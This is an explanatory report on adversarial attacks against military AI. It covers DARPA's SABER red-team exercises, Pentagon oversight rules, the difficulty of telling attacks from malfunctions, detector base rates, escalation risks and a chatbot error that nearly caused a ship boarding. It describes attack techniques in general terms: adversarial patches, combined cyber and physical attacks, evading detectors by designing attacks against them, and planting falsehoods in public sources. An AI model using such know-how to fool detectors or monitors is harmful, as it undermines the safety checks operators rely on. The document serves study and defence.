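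SABER is meant to fill this gap with a red team, a group authorized to attack a system as an enemy would. The team will target autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) outlines a 24-month, four-stage program in which the team repeatedly attacks the same kinds of systems and improves its techniques between exercises.

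DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two features that make these exercises more informative than the patch experiments on parked cars. First, the red team has to consider effects on several sensors, so fooling one camera may not be enough. The ground vehicle has color cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has color and thermal cameras. Second, DARPA will give the team different amounts of information about the systems to measure how much an attacker's access matters. Zhang and colleagues at RAND called many attacks infeasible largely because they require so much knowledge of the target, and the exercises could test that claim.

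The red team can use cyberattacks, electronic warfare and physical methods as well as adversarial examples. A $3.9 million SABER contract that DARPA awarded BAE Systems in February 2026 covers all of these, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, considers combining them the least explored part of the problem.

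As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises, and it may keep some of them secret. If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the program will end in early 2028. Some of the vehicles it was designed to assess could be in service before then.

### What the rules require

The US Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It calls for testing to show that such weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. Adversarial patches are one such countermeasure. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status, and training must cover the system's limitations. The weapon's design must also let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as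 quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

An operator can meet these requirements without being able to explain the system's individual decisions. Someone who knows that a detector performs badly in fog can use it sensibly, even though no current method reliably explains why it missed a particular truck.

President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) says the aims of the presidential memo behind the order include AI systems that are reliable, robust and protected from unauthorized interference. The new directive will need to cover more than unauthorized interference, because an enemy can fool an AI system by painting its own truck, without interfering with anything the US military owns.

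Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Under any definition, the directive doesn't cover a chatbot an intelligence analyst uses to write a report, though such a report can also start a military operation.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how the Pentagon applies a looser set of guidelines, its 2021 principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 AI projects, including tools for finding targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their system in the field, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. The sample was small,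 and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, investigators may have no record of how a system normally behaves, which makes a failure harder to notice. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026.

The Pentagon also plans to rely more on performance in combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Under the project, the military will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to choose which systems to buy in large numbers. This will expose systems that break down in mud or lose their radio link, but it is a weaker test of resistance to attack, because an enemy may not have started trying to fool the software yet.

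### Why the cause is harder to find in war

The engineer investigating the misclassified fire engine had the photograph, knew the correct label and could take more pictures of the same street. A military investigator may have none of these. If a drone flies over a wood and detects nothing, the wood may have been empty or the software may have missed a truck, and nobody can tell which unless somebody else saw the truck. False targets are easier to notice because someone may inspect the site of a strike, but the enemy may hold the site, and the strike may have destroyed the object that fooled the software.

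The sensor data may be gone too. A drone that hits its target destroys its own memory, and one that sends video by radio usually compresses it first, which can erase faint changes to the pixels. Even with a good recording, the investigator needs the exact version of the model that was running. The army may have the recording but not the model's weights, because they belong to a contractor who isn't cleared to see the recording.

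Accidents in peacetime tests already show some of these difficulties. In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another, from a rival company, ran into it and vaulted over its deck. *The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters investigation, traced this accident, and another in which a support boat capsized, to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. That explanation came from one anonymous person with direct knowledge. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, even though the test took place in home waters and the collision was caught on video.

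In war, people may also blame AI before they know what happened. In late February 2026, a US missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was reportedly using AI on a large scale to select targets in that war, but sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that didn't exchange information. Investigators can find a written note afterwards, but if an image network had mistaken the building for a barracks, they would have had only its scores and activations to examine.

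When the evidence survives, experiments can narrow down the cause. Investigators who capture a truck with a suspicious pattern can photograph it from the original height and angle, with the pattern exposed and then covered. If the detector finds the truck only when the pattern is covered, the pattern probably caused the miss. They can then try random patterns in the same colors. If those hide the truck just as well, the paint may have been ordinary camouflage, but if the original works far better, somebody probably optimized it against a similar model. But these experiments take days, and a commander may have only minutes to decide whether to keep using other drones with the same software.

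### What an alarm is worth

An automatic detector could give that commander a faster answer. Suppose an army has one that flags any failure that looks like an attack. It catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary malfunctions. Suppose also that 1 failure in 200 is an attack.

If 10 out of 2,000 failures are attacks and the other 1,990 are malfunctions, a detector that catches 9 of the attacks might also raise an alarm for about 100 malfunctions. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms, or about 8%, would be for attacks.

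The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds. An alarm is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely after an attack as after a malfunction, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. The odds start at 1 to 199 and rise to 18 to 199, or 8.3%. The same detector gives very different answers when attacks are more common:

| Share of failures that are attacks | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
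| 1 in 200 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% |

If 1 in 200 failures is an attack, catching every attack would raise the chance that an alarm is correct only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 47%. The detector is more useful when it raises no alarm, because the chance that the failure was an attack is then only about 1 in 1,900.

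Nobody knows what share of failures in a war are attacks. RAND's finding that many attacks are infeasible suggests the share is low, but it could rise suddenly if an enemy captured a drone and copied its model. Two officers who see the same alarm can therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because one assumes that 1 failure in 200 is an attack and the other, in the middle of a crisis, assumes 1 in 5.

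The 90% detection rate is also optimistic, because an army can measure it only on attacks it already knows. Carlini and Wagner got past many kinds of detectors by designing attacks against them. If such an attack set off the detector only 5% of the time, as often as a malfunction does, an alarm would not help the army tell the two apart.

### Mistaking one for the other

Confusing a malfunction with an attack is more dangerous when two states are close to fighting. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examines this danger through five scenarios of attacks on military AI. It finds that attacks can lead to miscalculation and mistrust because it is hard to tell a fragile model's normal errors from deliberate interference, and hard to identify who is responsible.

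Mistaking a malfunction for an attack can do harm, and so can the reverse. Suppose a country's surveillance software loses track of a rival's submarines during a standoff. If a faulty update is the cause but the government believes the rival did it to prepare a strike, the government may strike first. If the rival is the cause but the government blames an update, it may keep relying on software that the rival controls.

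RAND Europe also points out that non-state groups can now obtain the tools for such attacks, so there are more possible suspects. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communication systems, an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally affect nuclear ones. Allies and enemies may take a state's defenses less seriously if they believe its AI is vulnerable, even if it isn't.

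According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, discovering an intrusion can itself lead to war. Leaders who learn that someone has compromised an AI system may doubt whether their most important weapons will work or survive. If war seems close, they may use those weapons while they still can. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, adds that AI can increase the pressure to act by shortening the time available for a decision, and that an unexplained recommendation from a decision-support system can have the same effect.

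These are arguments about what could happen, without estimates of how likely it is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on stability may also shift as armed forces gain knowledge and experience of the technology. For example, an officer who has seen a detector fail every foggy morning for a year is less likely to suspect sabotage when it next fails in fog.

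RAND Europe recommends that governments treat these attacks as a risk to stability between states as well as a technical problem. It advises them to share information about incidents with allies, review serious incidents, and prepare fallback options for when an AI system fails. It also advises them to agree on communication channels with rivals and make clear which attacks they would not tolerate. The fallback options look most useful in the short term, because they help whatever the cause. A ship's crew that can return to manual tracking, for example, can do so before knowing why the software failed.

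People disagree about how much of this is new. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, notes that some ways of attacking military AI are not unique to it. Soldiers have long used decoys and false radio signals, and their opponents have long wondered whether a silent radar was broken or jammed. Turek, by contrast, says that AI systems inherit ordinary software weaknesses but also have types of vulnerability unique to AI, such as the sticker that makes a detector mistake a tank for a school bus.

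Both positions are partly right. A sticker that fools software serves the same purpose as a decoy that fools a pilot, and some remedies, such as second sensors and human checks, apply to both. But engineers can usually work out why a decoy fooled a radar, because they know what the radar measures and how it processes the signal. They often can't work out why a neural network was fooled, so they are less able to predict what else will fool it.

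### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best-known near miss involving military AI apparently happened without an attacker. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air as armed personnel got ready to board it.

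According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarizes CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made the error harder to catch because the report looked like any other.

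Officials reexamined the report shortly before the operation and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation before anything happened at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

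CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to CNN's questions. The public account therefore comes entirely from anonymous sources and doesn't explain why the chatbot reached its conclusion.

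No source describes the error as an adversarial attack, and chatbots make mistakes like this without being attacked. But the chatbot drew partly on public information, which outsiders can write, and a planted falsehood could have produced the same report. To rule that out, an investigator would need the analyst's questions, the documents the chatbot used and the exact version of the model. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the military kept any of them. Sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, the US government has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.
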